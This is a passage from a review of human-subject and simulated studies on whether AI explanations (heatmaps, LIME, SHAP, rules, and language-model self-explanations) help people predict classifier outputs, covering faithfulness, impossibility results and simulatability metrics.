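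Scores in the 100% group fell into two clusters. Of its 51 members, 23 got at least 80% of the test curves right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Nobody in the groups with 70% or 55% overlap scored above 75%. Correct heatmaps therefore let some people work out the task but helped the rest little, if at all. The researchers could not explain this split. Six people in the 100% group described only the highlighting and never mentioned the curve underneath, which suggests that they had not understood what the colours were for.

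Predicting well and knowing the rule didn't always go together either. Of the 23 high scorers in the 100% group, 12 named peaks and valleys as the pattern, nine named something else, such as a trend, and two reported no pattern. Abstract curves are hard to describe, so people may have learned to use the highlighted shape without being able to put it into words. In the 85% group, 17 people named the right pattern, but only eight of them scored at least 80%.

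People's sense of understanding fell much less than their accuracy. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, where predictions were barely better than guesses, 40% and 37% still agreed. Among people who saw correct heatmaps, the ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43). In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero, so asking people how well they understood the AI would not have shown that the heatmaps were wrong.

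The experiment had no group that saw plain curves. Such a group would probably have scored near 50%, since the added shape was hard to find, but misplaced heatmaps may also have drawn attention away from shapes that some people would have noticed on their own. The overlap percentages are not values of $q$ in the formula, because someone who knew the rule might still recognise a peak with only 55% of the highlighting on it.

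### Other comparisons of better and worse explanations

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) also varied faithfulness deliberately, and their figures do correspond to $q$. Participants diagnosed imaginary aliens as healthy or sick from a few measurements, using weights that showed how each measurement affected health. The most detailed explanations failed to match the underlying function on 7% of inputs, and a shorter version failed on 4%. Two other kinds used the same weights for every alien and failed on 34% and 40%.

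If participants had applied the weights correctly 80% of the time, the formula would predict scores of about 76% and 78% with the two faithful kinds of explanation, and 60% and 56% with the two unfaithful kinds. Gaps that large should be visible even in a small study. The detailed faithful explanations beat the least faithful ones (p = .01), but their advantage over the ones that were wrong 34% of the time was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .02). The shorter faithful explanations were not reliably better than either unfaithful kind.

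The groups had only about ten people each, so finding no difference between some of them is weak evidence that there was none. The positive result also calls for some caution, because the researchers favoured test questions that a simulated user had answered correctly only with the explanation they expected to work best. As in Baer and colleagues' experiment, some people worked out how to use the explanations and others never did. In one test, scores clustered near 30 out of 30 and near 15, the score expected from guessing.

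The link between an explanation's faithfulness and people's predictions is harder to see with real image classifiers. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) showed 166 technology graduates heatmaps made by one of three methods: LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation. They asked participants to judge which photographs the classifier would label correctly. Guided Backpropagation scored best on two of three faithfulness tests, but people did best with Grad-CAM. They misjudged 37% of the photographs with Grad-CAM and about 40% with LIME. The error rate with Guided Backpropagation was in between and not significantly different from the rate with Grad-CAM.

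The faithfulness tests also contradicted each other. People tended to estimate the classifier's performance more accurately with LIME heatmaps that scored higher on one test, but less accurately with those that scored higher on another. Colin and colleagues likewise found no clear link between faithfulness scores and usefulness. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the methods also produce very different-looking pictures. For example, Grad-CAM shows broad patches of colour, while Guided Backpropagation highlights edges. Because the tests are so unreliable, a weak correlation between their scores and usefulness is also poor evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter.

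People sometimes don't seem to respond even to large differences between explanations. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) compared heatmaps from a good model, heatmaps from a model that had learned misleading patterns, and random heatmaps that ignored the picture. None of the three kinds of heatmap significantly affected people's accuracy at the task, their trust in the model or their understanding of it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier and were right 52% of the time. When one of the two heatmap methods pointed to the right concept, the other always pointed to the wrong one, so at least part of the failure came from the heatmaps rather than the people reading them.

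Misleading explanations can also leave people worse at predicting a classifier than no explanation would. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) notes that in Colin and colleagues' experiment, people who saw maps unrelated to the classifier predicted it less well than people who saw no maps. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) found that for 33 of 89 images, an explanation made people's answers match the classifier less often. That study did not check whether those 33 explanations were false, and a true explanation that people misread would have the same effect.

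### Heatmaps built to reveal the answer

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested two standard heatmap methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM, alongside an artificial "oracle" heatmap designed to be as informative as possible. If people could not use even the oracle heatmap, the problem would not be the heatmaps' accuracy.

The study recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience, excluded one, and divided the rest into seven groups. One group saw no heatmaps. The other six each saw one of three kinds, either only on the 32 examples they studied for each task or on the test questions as well. Each group had five to seven people.

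The first task involved two networks meant to detect buses and trains. One had learned from correct labels, and the other from photographs of cars, vans and trucks mislabelled as buses and trains. Participants judged which network was more likely to classify each of 12 photographs correctly and answered three questions about which to deploy. In the second task, a counterfactual simulation, participants saw a photograph and one network's output for it, then predicted whether the output would change if about a third of the picture were blurred.

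The researchers drew the oracle heatmaps by their own rules. In the first task, the difference between the two networks' heatmaps always indicated the right answer. In the second, the heatmap usually highlighted a vehicle if the network had detected a bus or train, and was a random scatter if it had not. A scatter meant that no blur would change the output. When a vehicle was highlighted, participants still had to judge whether the blur hid enough of it to change the output.

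| Heatmaps | Choosing the better network | p | Predicting the effect of a blur | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% ± 9.7 | | 56.9% ± 11.5 | |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% ± 9.1 | .074 | 65.3% ± 12.3 | .459 |
| GradCAM, examples only | 68.6% ± 8.9 | .906 | 63.1% ± 10.4 | .438 |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% ± 9.3 | .518 | 54.2% ± 11.6 | .740 |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% ± 10.4 | .010 | 63.3% ± 11.2 | .398 |
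| GradCAM, examples and test | 66.7% ± 9.8 | .875 | 58.3% ± 11.5 | .867 |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% ± 8.9 | .249 | 68.1% ± 10.8 | .171 |

No condition differed significantly from the group without heatmaps after correction for six comparisons per task. The result closest to significance was a 19-point fall with SmoothGrad on the test questions.

The oracle may have helped despite this null result. Participants who had it throughout scored 7.8 points higher on the first task and 11.2 points higher on the second. Calculated from the published margins, the 95% intervals for those gains are roughly −5 to +21 and −5 to +27. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the published margins are about the size they would be if every answer were independent, but six people gave all the answers in each of these groups.

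On the first task, the oracle group got about a quarter of the questions wrong, even though its heatmaps always indicated the right answer. People had to work out what the highlighting meant, and they came to very different conclusions. One decided that a network looked for smooth lines. The group's score is more informative than the comparison because it shows that people can fail to use a heatmap that contains everything they need. The oracle is not a good test of faithfulness in the usual sense, since its patterns came from the researchers' rules, not from the networks.

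The heatmaps may also have distracted people. On the blur task, five of the six people without heatmaps noticed that the output never changed unless the network had initially detected a bus or train. Only four of the 12 who saw oracle heatmaps and three of the 24 who saw standard ones mentioned this. On the other task, oracle heatmaps seemed to help people describe the networks. Five of the 12 people who saw them noticed how one network reacted to cars, compared with one of the six without heatmaps, but the oracle group's choices were not reliably better.

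### A partial cause

Explanations that misdescribe the model account for part of the shortfall. Baer and colleagues' results suggest that a bad enough error in an explanation can remove nearly all of its benefit. But correcting the error would not be enough, since more than half of the people with fully correct heatmaps in their experiment scored below 80%. Arora and colleagues gave people the exact coefficients of a linear model, which describe it without error, and people still did not get better at predicting its output.

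Hase and Bansal's results also suggest this. Their prototypes and decision-boundary paths didn't rely on a surrogate, though the words marked as important in a prototype display could still have been misleading. Neither method produced a measurable gain in the forward test.

More faithful explanations would improve predictions most where people already know how to use them. By the formula, raising $q$ from 0.9 to 1 adds 6 percentage points to accuracy if people apply explanations correctly 80% of the time, but only 2 points if they do so 60% of the time.

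An explanation that is accurate for one input can also mislead people about another. In another of Nofshin and colleagues' tests, participants predicted whether an alien's risk score would rise or fall when one measurement changed. The measurement $x$ contributed $20x + 5\sin(20x)$ to the score, which is a rising line with ripples. The line has a slope of 20, but the slope at a single point ranges from −80 to 120. The most faithful local explanations gave the slope around the current value. Others gave the overall trend, and their squared error near that value was about seven times as large. Among the better-scoring half of participants, those who saw the trend still did better than those who saw the local slope, though the difference was not significant among all participants. The local slope is accurate only within part of a ripple, and the questions could involve larger changes.

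## Explanations that answer a different question from the one tested

An accurate explanation can still leave out what a user needs to predict a classifier's output. It may apply to too few inputs, or describe a single input when the user needs a rule that holds for others. It may also show how much a feature contributed to an output when the user has to predict how changing that feature would affect the output.

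### Explanations that do not apply to the test item

No explanation method helped on one item in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test. The original review, which the classifier labelled positive, was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The edited version, which it labelled negative, was "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". After seeing explanations, users got only 7 of 13 answers right.

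The Anchors rule was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for the classifier to label a review positive. The edit removed that word, and the rule gave no information about reviews without it.

LIME listed five words, each with a weight smaller than 0.04, on top of a baseline of 0.91. Three of the five were the words the edit replaced. Without them, the surrogate's score would still be at least 0.83, so a user who did the sum would have wrongly predicted "positive". Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME had failed to find the words the positive label depended on. Another possibility is that the label depended on none of the replaced words and that a new word, such as "devoid", turned it negative. LIME gives weights only to words in the original review, so its explanation could not have shown the effect of a word the edit added.

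The other two methods were no clearer. The decision-boundary path led to a different negative review, and users could not easily tell whether the edited review resembled it in the ways that mattered. The prototype was a review of another film, with no words marked as important.

Hase and Bansal contrast this with an edited review on which LIME and prototypes seemed to help. The edit changed "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME's weights for "funny" and "moment", plus the baseline, added up to 1.04, while the weight for "sucks" was −0.23. The edit kept both favourable words and replaced "sucks" with a word of similar meaning, so the weights still led to the right prediction. Two chosen examples can't show how often either situation arose, but they show why the same method can help with one edit and fail on another.

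A user could still learn something from a rule when an edit removed its words. Users knew that half the edits changed the classifier's output. If edits that keep the rule's words rarely change the output, edits that remove them must change it more than half the time, so "changed" is the better guess. But to work this out, users must also reason about how the researchers built the test. They must also assume that the rule is about as reliable on the test's edits as on the variants the Anchors algorithm tried, which may not be true.

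In the forward test, the gain from rules depends on how many inputs they cover. Suppose a user studies $n$ rules, each covering a share $c$ of inputs and correct for a share $p$ of those. If the user would otherwise predict correctly at a rate $b$, the rules can add at most

$$n \times c \times (p - b) = 16 \times 0.01 \times (0.95 - 0.70) = 0.04$$

From a baseline of 70%, 16 rules that each cover 1% of inputs with 95% precision can raise accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. That gain requires that no two rules overlap and that the user remember all of them and notice whenever one applies.

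These figures are invented, but 1% coverage may be too high for film reviews. A word would have to appear in about 107 of the 10,662 excerpts to reach 1%, and "bittersweet" is probably rarer than that. Low coverage alone could keep the forward gain from Anchors on reviews too small for Hase and Bansal's experiment to detect. It is a weaker explanation for tabular data, because Ribeiro and colleagues found that ten well-chosen rules covered about half the records of released prisoners. That would allow a gain of 12.5 points at the same precision and baseline.

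The limit applies only to users who take the rules literally. Someone who reads the rule about "bittersweet" may guess, perhaps correctly, that the classifier also treats "poignant" as positive, but the explanation gives no evidence for that guess.

Choosing which cases to explain could raise coverage. Hase and Bansal did not select examples this way because the available techniques don't work for prototypes or decision-boundary paths, and they acknowledge that LIME and Anchors might have done better if they had. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) offers some support for the idea. In that study, 46 people with technical backgrounds predicted how a neural network would classify apartments by price. Participants did better with both LIME and SHAP after the researchers added explanations of misclassified apartments and of counterfactual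 cases. The study had no group without explanations, and the extra explanations came in the last of three assignments, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

### What a feature contributed and what changing it would do

SHAP divides a model's output among its features using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. It starts from a reference input, such as an average case, and switches features one at a time to their actual values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature switches, taken over every order in which the features could switch:

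$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $P$ is the set of all $p$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the others keep their reference values.

With a single feature, there is only one order, so the Shapley value is the output minus the reference output. For example, the model $f(x) = 4x - x^2$ has an output of 0 at the reference $x = 0$.

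| $x$ | Output | Shapley value | Slope at $x$ | Output if $x$ rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +3 | +2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | +4 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | +3 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −5 |

The Shapley value at $x = 3$ is +3 because the output there is 3 higher than at the reference. A user might take this to mean that raising $x$ would raise the output, but raising it to 4 lowers the output to 0. The Shapley value is also +3 at $x = 1$, where raising $x$ by 1 does raise the output. The slope has the right sign in both cases, but it is reliable only for small changes. At $x = 1$ the slope is positive, yet raising $x$ to 4 lowers the output from 3 to 0.

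In a study of cancer trials cited in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. This does not follow, because in the last row of the table the Shapley value is 0 but the output falls by 5 when $x$ rises by 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Their theorem concerns a user who must decide between two possible behaviours of a model near a given input, such as rising and falling as one feature increases, and who has only the attributions to go on. It has four conditions:

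- The method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the reference inputs.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the model just adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.
- The feature can vary continuously over an interval wider than the range in question, and some reference inputs have values inside that interval but outside the range.
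- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either way within the range and consist of straight-line pieces outside it.

SHAP meets the first two conditions, as does integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's slopes along the path from a reference input to the actual one. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the last. Under these conditions, any way of deciding from the attributions satisfies

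$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

When a user has to decide whether a model is rising or falling, specificity is the chance of recognising a rising model and sensitivity is the chance of recognising a falling one. Each is measured on the model of that kind that the user recognises least often. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both. If a user recognises every falling model at least 80% of the time, there must be rising models that the user recognises at most 20% of the time, or at a rate arbitrarily close to 20%.

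The proof changes the model at points away from the input. For any behaviour within the range and any value of the feature's attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both. In the one-feature example, with the reference at 0, the models $4x - x^2$ and $x$ both have a Shapley value of +3 at $x = 3$. Raising $x$ to 4 lowers the first model's output to 0 and raises the second's to 4, so a user can't tell from the Shapley value which model is which.

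This is a worst-case result, and a user who knows more about the model can do better. For example, if the model is linear, the attributions reveal how it behaves. But the failures also occur in models that aren't contrived. Bilodeau and colleagues considered the simple family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve. For a suitable choice of reference inputs, the attribution at $x = 1$ differs in sign from the slope 25% to 50% of the time.

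They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method performed close to guessing on images.

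*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) disputes how surprising the theorem is. It contains a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions, with a single group of correlated features, and argues that a failure there is more surprising than one among complex functions. Bilodeau and colleagues, however, describe their own counterexamples as very simple. *Sum-of-Parts* also gives a positive result for methods that score groups of features together.

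The theorem does not explain Hase and Bansal's results, because none of the methods they tested is known to meet its conditions. LIME is a local method, and its scores are closer to slopes than to Shapley values. The theorem also assumes a continuous feature, but a word in a review is either present or absent.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of running the model on many altered inputs. In one example, about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether a model responds to any of ten features, with no false alarms and more than a 90% chance of detecting a real response. Anyone with access to the model can do this, but in a simulation test, running the model on the edited input would reveal the answer.

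### Missing information and unused information

When people fail to predict a model, the explanation may not contain the answer, or they may not have found it. Chen and colleagues designed SimEval to tell researchers which explanations are worth testing on people, and its results also help to separate these two failures. It has three steps:

1. The researchers generate many questions. Each pairs what a participant would see, such as an input and its explanation, with the correct answer.
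2. They train a machine-learning program on some of the questions, so that it learns to answer from the same material.
3. They test the program on new questions.

They repeat this for each explanation method and for questions without explanations. If the program does well, the explanation contains the answer in some form. If it does badly, the answer is probably missing, although a better program might still find it.

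In their counterfactual questions, Chen and colleagues asked whether the output of a two-feature model would rise if the second feature rose. Each model's output was shaped like a saddle, so the answer depended on which side of a turning point the input lay. They used a different model for every question so that the program could not memorise where one model rose and fell instead of using the explanations. People answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it.

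The table includes a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. People in that condition had to predict the output of the GAM itself, so the comparison with the other conditions is less exact.

| Explanation | Program after 4 examples | After 100 | After 1,000 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 92.9% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| SHAP | 56.3% | 57.3% | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
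| GAM | 56.0% | 57.3% | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| None | 52.1% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |

With SHAP explanations, the program scored only 4.6 points higher than it did without explanations, even when given 1,000 examples. The SHAP values lacked most of the information needed to predict the classifier, as the example of $4x - x^2$ would suggest, so people could not have done much better by studying them harder.

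LIME did provide the information needed to answer the question. The program needed only four examples to pass 90%, presumably because LIME's weight approximates the local slope and the sign of the weight is the answer. People did significantly better with LIME than in any other condition, but they still scored 30 points lower than the program. Their scores also varied about twice as much as the scores of people who saw SHAP (standard deviations of 28.2 and 14.0). Chen and colleagues think that many participants, but not all, worked out how to use the weights.

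The methods ranked differently in another experiment, where people judged whether a model's training data contained a particular fault. The researchers had introduced the fault by replacing some high earners' ages with the average age. This time people saw charts of the explanations for 1,000 records at once. They were right 67.4% of the time with SHAP, 64.4% with GAM and 48.0% with LIME, against 40.7% when they saw only the model's outputs. SHAP and GAM were both significantly better than LIME. So SHAP helped people find a fault in the data but not predict the effect of a change, a difference that a single usefulness score would not show.

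The program's accuracy is an imperfect measure of the information in an explanation. With LIME, a different kind of program scored 48% on the counterfactual questions after 16 examples and 99.6% after 64, so a low score can mean that the program was given too few examples. The program is also not a substitute for a human reader. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), which applied SimEval to fraud detection, stresses that the method measures the predictive power of explanations and does not try to reproduce how users decide.

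SimEval's forward test is less useful for interpreting Hase and Bansal's results. Chen and colleagues' program was given an explanation of the input whose output it had to predict, while Hase and Bansal's users were not. The program reached 100% with the full LIME display, which includes the surrogate's own prediction. With the weights alone it reached 96.3%, against 88.7% without explanations, but much of that advantage could be leakage. Measuring how much information the explanations gave Hase and Bansal's users would require training a program on explained examples and then having it predict outputs for inputs without explanations.

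### From one review to the next

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested whether people predict a model's output on new inputs better after seeing global explanations than after seeing local ones. Their 173 participants, recruited online, predicted whether a model would label a hotel review genuine or fake. People can spot fake reviews only about 60% of the time, so participants had few useful preconceptions to rely on.

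One model was linear, with a fixed weight for each word, and classified 87.8% of reviews correctly. The other was BERT, a neural network that takes account of the words around each word, which classified 89.8% correctly. The researchers divided participants into seven groups of about 25. Two groups worked with the linear model, one without explanations and one with its word weights shown as highlights. Of the five groups that worked with BERT, one had no explanations, one saw LIME highlights and one saw highlights from integrated gradients.

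The last two BERT groups saw global explanations, which came from a linear surrogate trained to imitate BERT's labels on about 13,700 further hotel reviews. The surrogate matched BERT on 88.2% of them. One group saw highlights based on the surrogate's weight for each word, which is the same in every review. The other saw the same highlights and a cue list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label.

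Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training reviews so that they had less to remember. For each review, they first guessed the model's label. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in its label, without changing the hotel experience it described. The model's label and confidence updated as they typed. Participants saw explanations only while editing the training reviews, so on the test reviews they had to rely on what they had learned.

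| Model | Explanation during training | Labels guessed correctly | Fall in confidence at test (points) | Labels flipped at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear | Its own word weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT | Surrogate's word weights | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
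| BERT | Surrogate's word weights and cue list | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. The five intervals are narrower than Hase and Bansal's, and the highest upper limit is a gain of 8.8 points, for the surrogate's weights alone. But the accuracy figures include guesses from early in the session, when participants had seen few or no explanations, so they may understate what people knew by the end.

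When editing, however, people who had seen the surrogate's weights and the cue list reduced BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more than the group without explanations (interval 8.7 to 19.9). They also flipped 18.7 percentage points more of its labels. These differences come from the researchers' statistical model, so they don't exactly match the gaps in the table. With the surrogate's weights alone, the advantage was 5.0 points and not significant at the .05 level. LIME and integrated gradients had no clear effect at test. For the linear model, the paper's text describes a 3-point advantage from the word weights as significant, but the published interval includes zero (−0.2 to 6.0).

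The cue list was by far the most useful explanation for editing, although it described a model that imitated BERT rather than BERT itself. It may have helped because it was global, so people could take a word that lowered BERT's confidence in one review and try it in the next. But the list also gave people words to add that were not already in the review, which highlights cannot do. The experiment doesn't show how much each advantage contributed.

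Arora and colleagues recommend editing as a finer measure of understanding than guessing labels. They argue that a person may learn a few words that matter without knowing how all the words in a review combine. A correct guess requires both kinds of knowledge, while an edit can succeed with just the first. The results support them to the extent that differences between explanations appeared in the edits but not in the guesses.

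Even so, editing looks more like a different skill from guessing than a better measure of the same one. The group with the cue list edited best by a wide margin but guessed slightly worse than the group without explanations. A list of words that push BERT towards "fake" is almost all participants need to choose an edit, but it isn't enough to determine how BERT will classify a whole review. Participants could also try several edits and watch the confidence change. All groups had this feedback, so it can't account for the difference between them, but it did let participants improve their edits by trial and error. Editing is a reasonable test for someone who wants to change a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant, but an inspector needs to be able to predict the model's decisions.

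### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People often don't notice when an explanation doesn't contain the answer they need. If they did, they could ignore it and do no worse than without it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, found this in a study of 200 people in Britain. The study used a decision tree and a linear model to predict a person's risk of disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. Both models were simple enough to explain without error, so any misunderstanding came from how people read the explanations.

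Each participant saw four explanations: a chart of how important each feature was to the model, a map of how the prediction changed as two features varied, a counterfactual, and the model itself. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the statements true or false.

| Explanation | Correct on the statement it settled |
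|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% |
| Importance chart | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

The explanations did not give enough information to judge some of the statements. People recognised this most often with counterfactuals, but only 39% did so. They did significantly worse with the other three explanations. The map and the importance chart, which people understood best, were among the most likely to mislead them.

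One of the open statements about the importance chart was that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise their predicted risk. People could not tell this from the chart, because it showed only how much each feature mattered, not in which direction. Those who drew a conclusion anyway made the same mistake as someone who reads +3 to mean that raising $x$ will raise the output. They were also more confident than those who answered correctly. With the map and the counterfactual, a common error was to assume that the two features shown were the most important.

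Some of these people may have relied on what they knew about health. A person could reasonably expect a model to associate a higher BMI with a higher risk of diabetes, whatever the chart shows. Jalali and colleagues found this problem in a trial run, where participants judged features such as the crime rate by their everyday meaning, so the researchers replaced the feature names with codes. Xuan and colleagues kept the real names, so their figures probably overstate how often people misread the explanation itself.

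In a simulation test, filling the gap with background knowledge hurts people's predictions only on items where the model departs from their expectations, such as the classifier's mistakes, which made up half of Hase and Bansal's forward test. Even users who saw that an explanation did not settle the answer had to guess, because they could not skip a question.

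## Whether explanations written in words do better

Unlike a list of word weights, a sentence can show that "not" is favourable only when "bad" follows it. It can also give a general rule and its exceptions. If the format of the older explanations was the main obstacle, people should be much better at predicting what a model will do when they read its reasons in ordinary prose.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can write such reasons for their own answers. In a chain-of-thought explanation, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in a post-hoc explanation, it answers first and then justifies the answer. Neither kind necessarily describes how the model reached its answer, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. These explanations might still help someone predict the model's other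 answers.

### Scores without a baseline

The usual test comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). Annotators read a model's explanation and work out how it implies the model will answer related questions. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", they would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. They set aside questions the explanation doesn't settle. The explanation's precision is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers as they expected. Nobody measured how well the annotators would have predicted the answers without the explanation, so precision doesn't show how much the explanation helped.

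In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to news summaries and medical suggestions, where a reader can't be expected to predict the exact output. They broke each explanation into separate points, such as "include the key event", and annotators checked which points appeared in the model's output for a new article or patient. For GPT-4 Turbo, 81% to 89% of the points appeared in the summaries and 51% to 59% in the medical suggestions.

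The paper concludes that explanations help users predict the summaries better, but its figures can't show an improvement. There was no baseline, and most readers would expect a summary to include the key event without being told. The annotators also checked points against finished outputs instead of making predictions. The low medical scores are somewhat more informative, because they show that the model's outputs often didn't match its own explanations. Part of the shortfall may come from the procedure, though, since GPT-4 Turbo also split the explanations into points, and it split only 57% of the medical ones correctly.

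### What people gained

Hong and Roth did measure a baseline. They took 50 yes/no questions that require some reasoning, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and altered each in seven ways. For three of these, a language model wrote a follow-up question whose answer should be easy to guess from the answer to the original. The other four followed fixed rules, which the table lists with examples from the paper.

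The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. They saw a question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question, and predicted whether GPT-4 would answer the altered question "yes" or "no". They then predicted again, this time with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Each row of the table is based on 100 predictions without explanations and 100 with them.

| Altered question | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain in points |
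|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Premise reversed ("If there were no king of France but a president instead…") | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Facts added ("Given that this animal is a large wild tiger…") | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Word replaced ("car" becomes "sports car") | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Quantity changed ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 82% | 84% | +2 |

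The overall gain was 2 points, which could be due to chance. The margin of error for a single row is more than 10 points, so the table can't show which kind of question benefits most from explanations. The choice of question affected accuracy far more than the explanation did, since accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82%.

Leakage probably did not inflate the result much, because the explanation was about the original question, whose answer participants already knew. Seeing the same questions a second time may have helped participants, as it may have in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but they report no significance test for the human results.

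Participants also wrote down how they reached each prediction. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also decided the altered question. When the alteration changed something the explanation hadn't mentioned, people had to guess. One wrote that the explanation applied "if all conditions align", but the follow-up question had changed the conditions. Some explanations led people to abandon correct predictions. For example, an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs led one participant to expect the model to call police work dangerous. As with rules and weights, either the explanation didn't cover the new case or people read too much into it.

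### Language models in place of people

Testing people is slow and expensive, so most studies of self-explanations use a second language model as the simulator. Hong and Roth found that explanations raised the score of a weaker simulator, GPT-3.5, by about 31 points on average across the models they studied, but raised that of a stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15.

Much of this difference comes from the scoring. The judges could decline to predict, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to answer every question. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1 reading GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations. The figures below are averages over the seven kinds of altered question, calculated from the published results. The last row assumes the judge would have got half the declined questions right.

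| GPT-4.1 as judge | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 64% | 81% | +17 |
| Right, counting declined questions as wrong | 54% | 70% | +16 |
| Right when attempting | 84% | 86% | +2 |
| Right if guessing on the rest | 72% | 79% | +7 |

The explanations mainly led the judge to answer more questions. This is somewhat useful, because the judge stayed accurate while attempting questions it had previously declined. But the gain most comparable to the human result is about 7 points rather than 16.

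The judges' predictions also often differed from people's. On the questions both answered, GPT-3.5 matched the human prediction about 60% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 57%, compared with 50% for coin flips.

Earlier studies had reported much better agreement between language models and people, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Chen, Zhong and colleagues found a kappa of 0.49 between GPT-4 and their annotators on yes/no questions, and 0.50 between annotators. Limpijankit and colleagues found 0.61 between GPT-4 Turbo and people on news summaries, compared with 0.54 among people. But the task in those studies was to judge what an explanation implied or whether a point appeared in a text. A language model can do that about as reliably as a person and still be poor at estimating what people would predict or how much an explanation would help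 them.

### The same evidence worded differently

In a later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the same two researchers compared feature attributions put into words with explanations that the models wrote themselves. Three small language models answered 1,204 questions about short Wikipedia passages. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, received a question and a model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. It made each prediction with and without an explanation of the first answer, which gave the study a baseline. The study had no human participants.

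The researchers found the attributions by altering parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the model's answer. They inserted the most influential sentence or word into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another version, GPT-4o-mini turned the same evidence into a more fluent explanation. The table gives the percentage-point gain in predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

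| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Both, in a template | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Both, rewritten fluently | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Post-hoc explanation | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Explanations did not do better just because they were written in fluent prose. A mechanical template that quoted a sentence did much better than a readable version of similar evidence, and better than the model's own post-hoc explanation. Chain-of-thought explanations did best by a wide margin.

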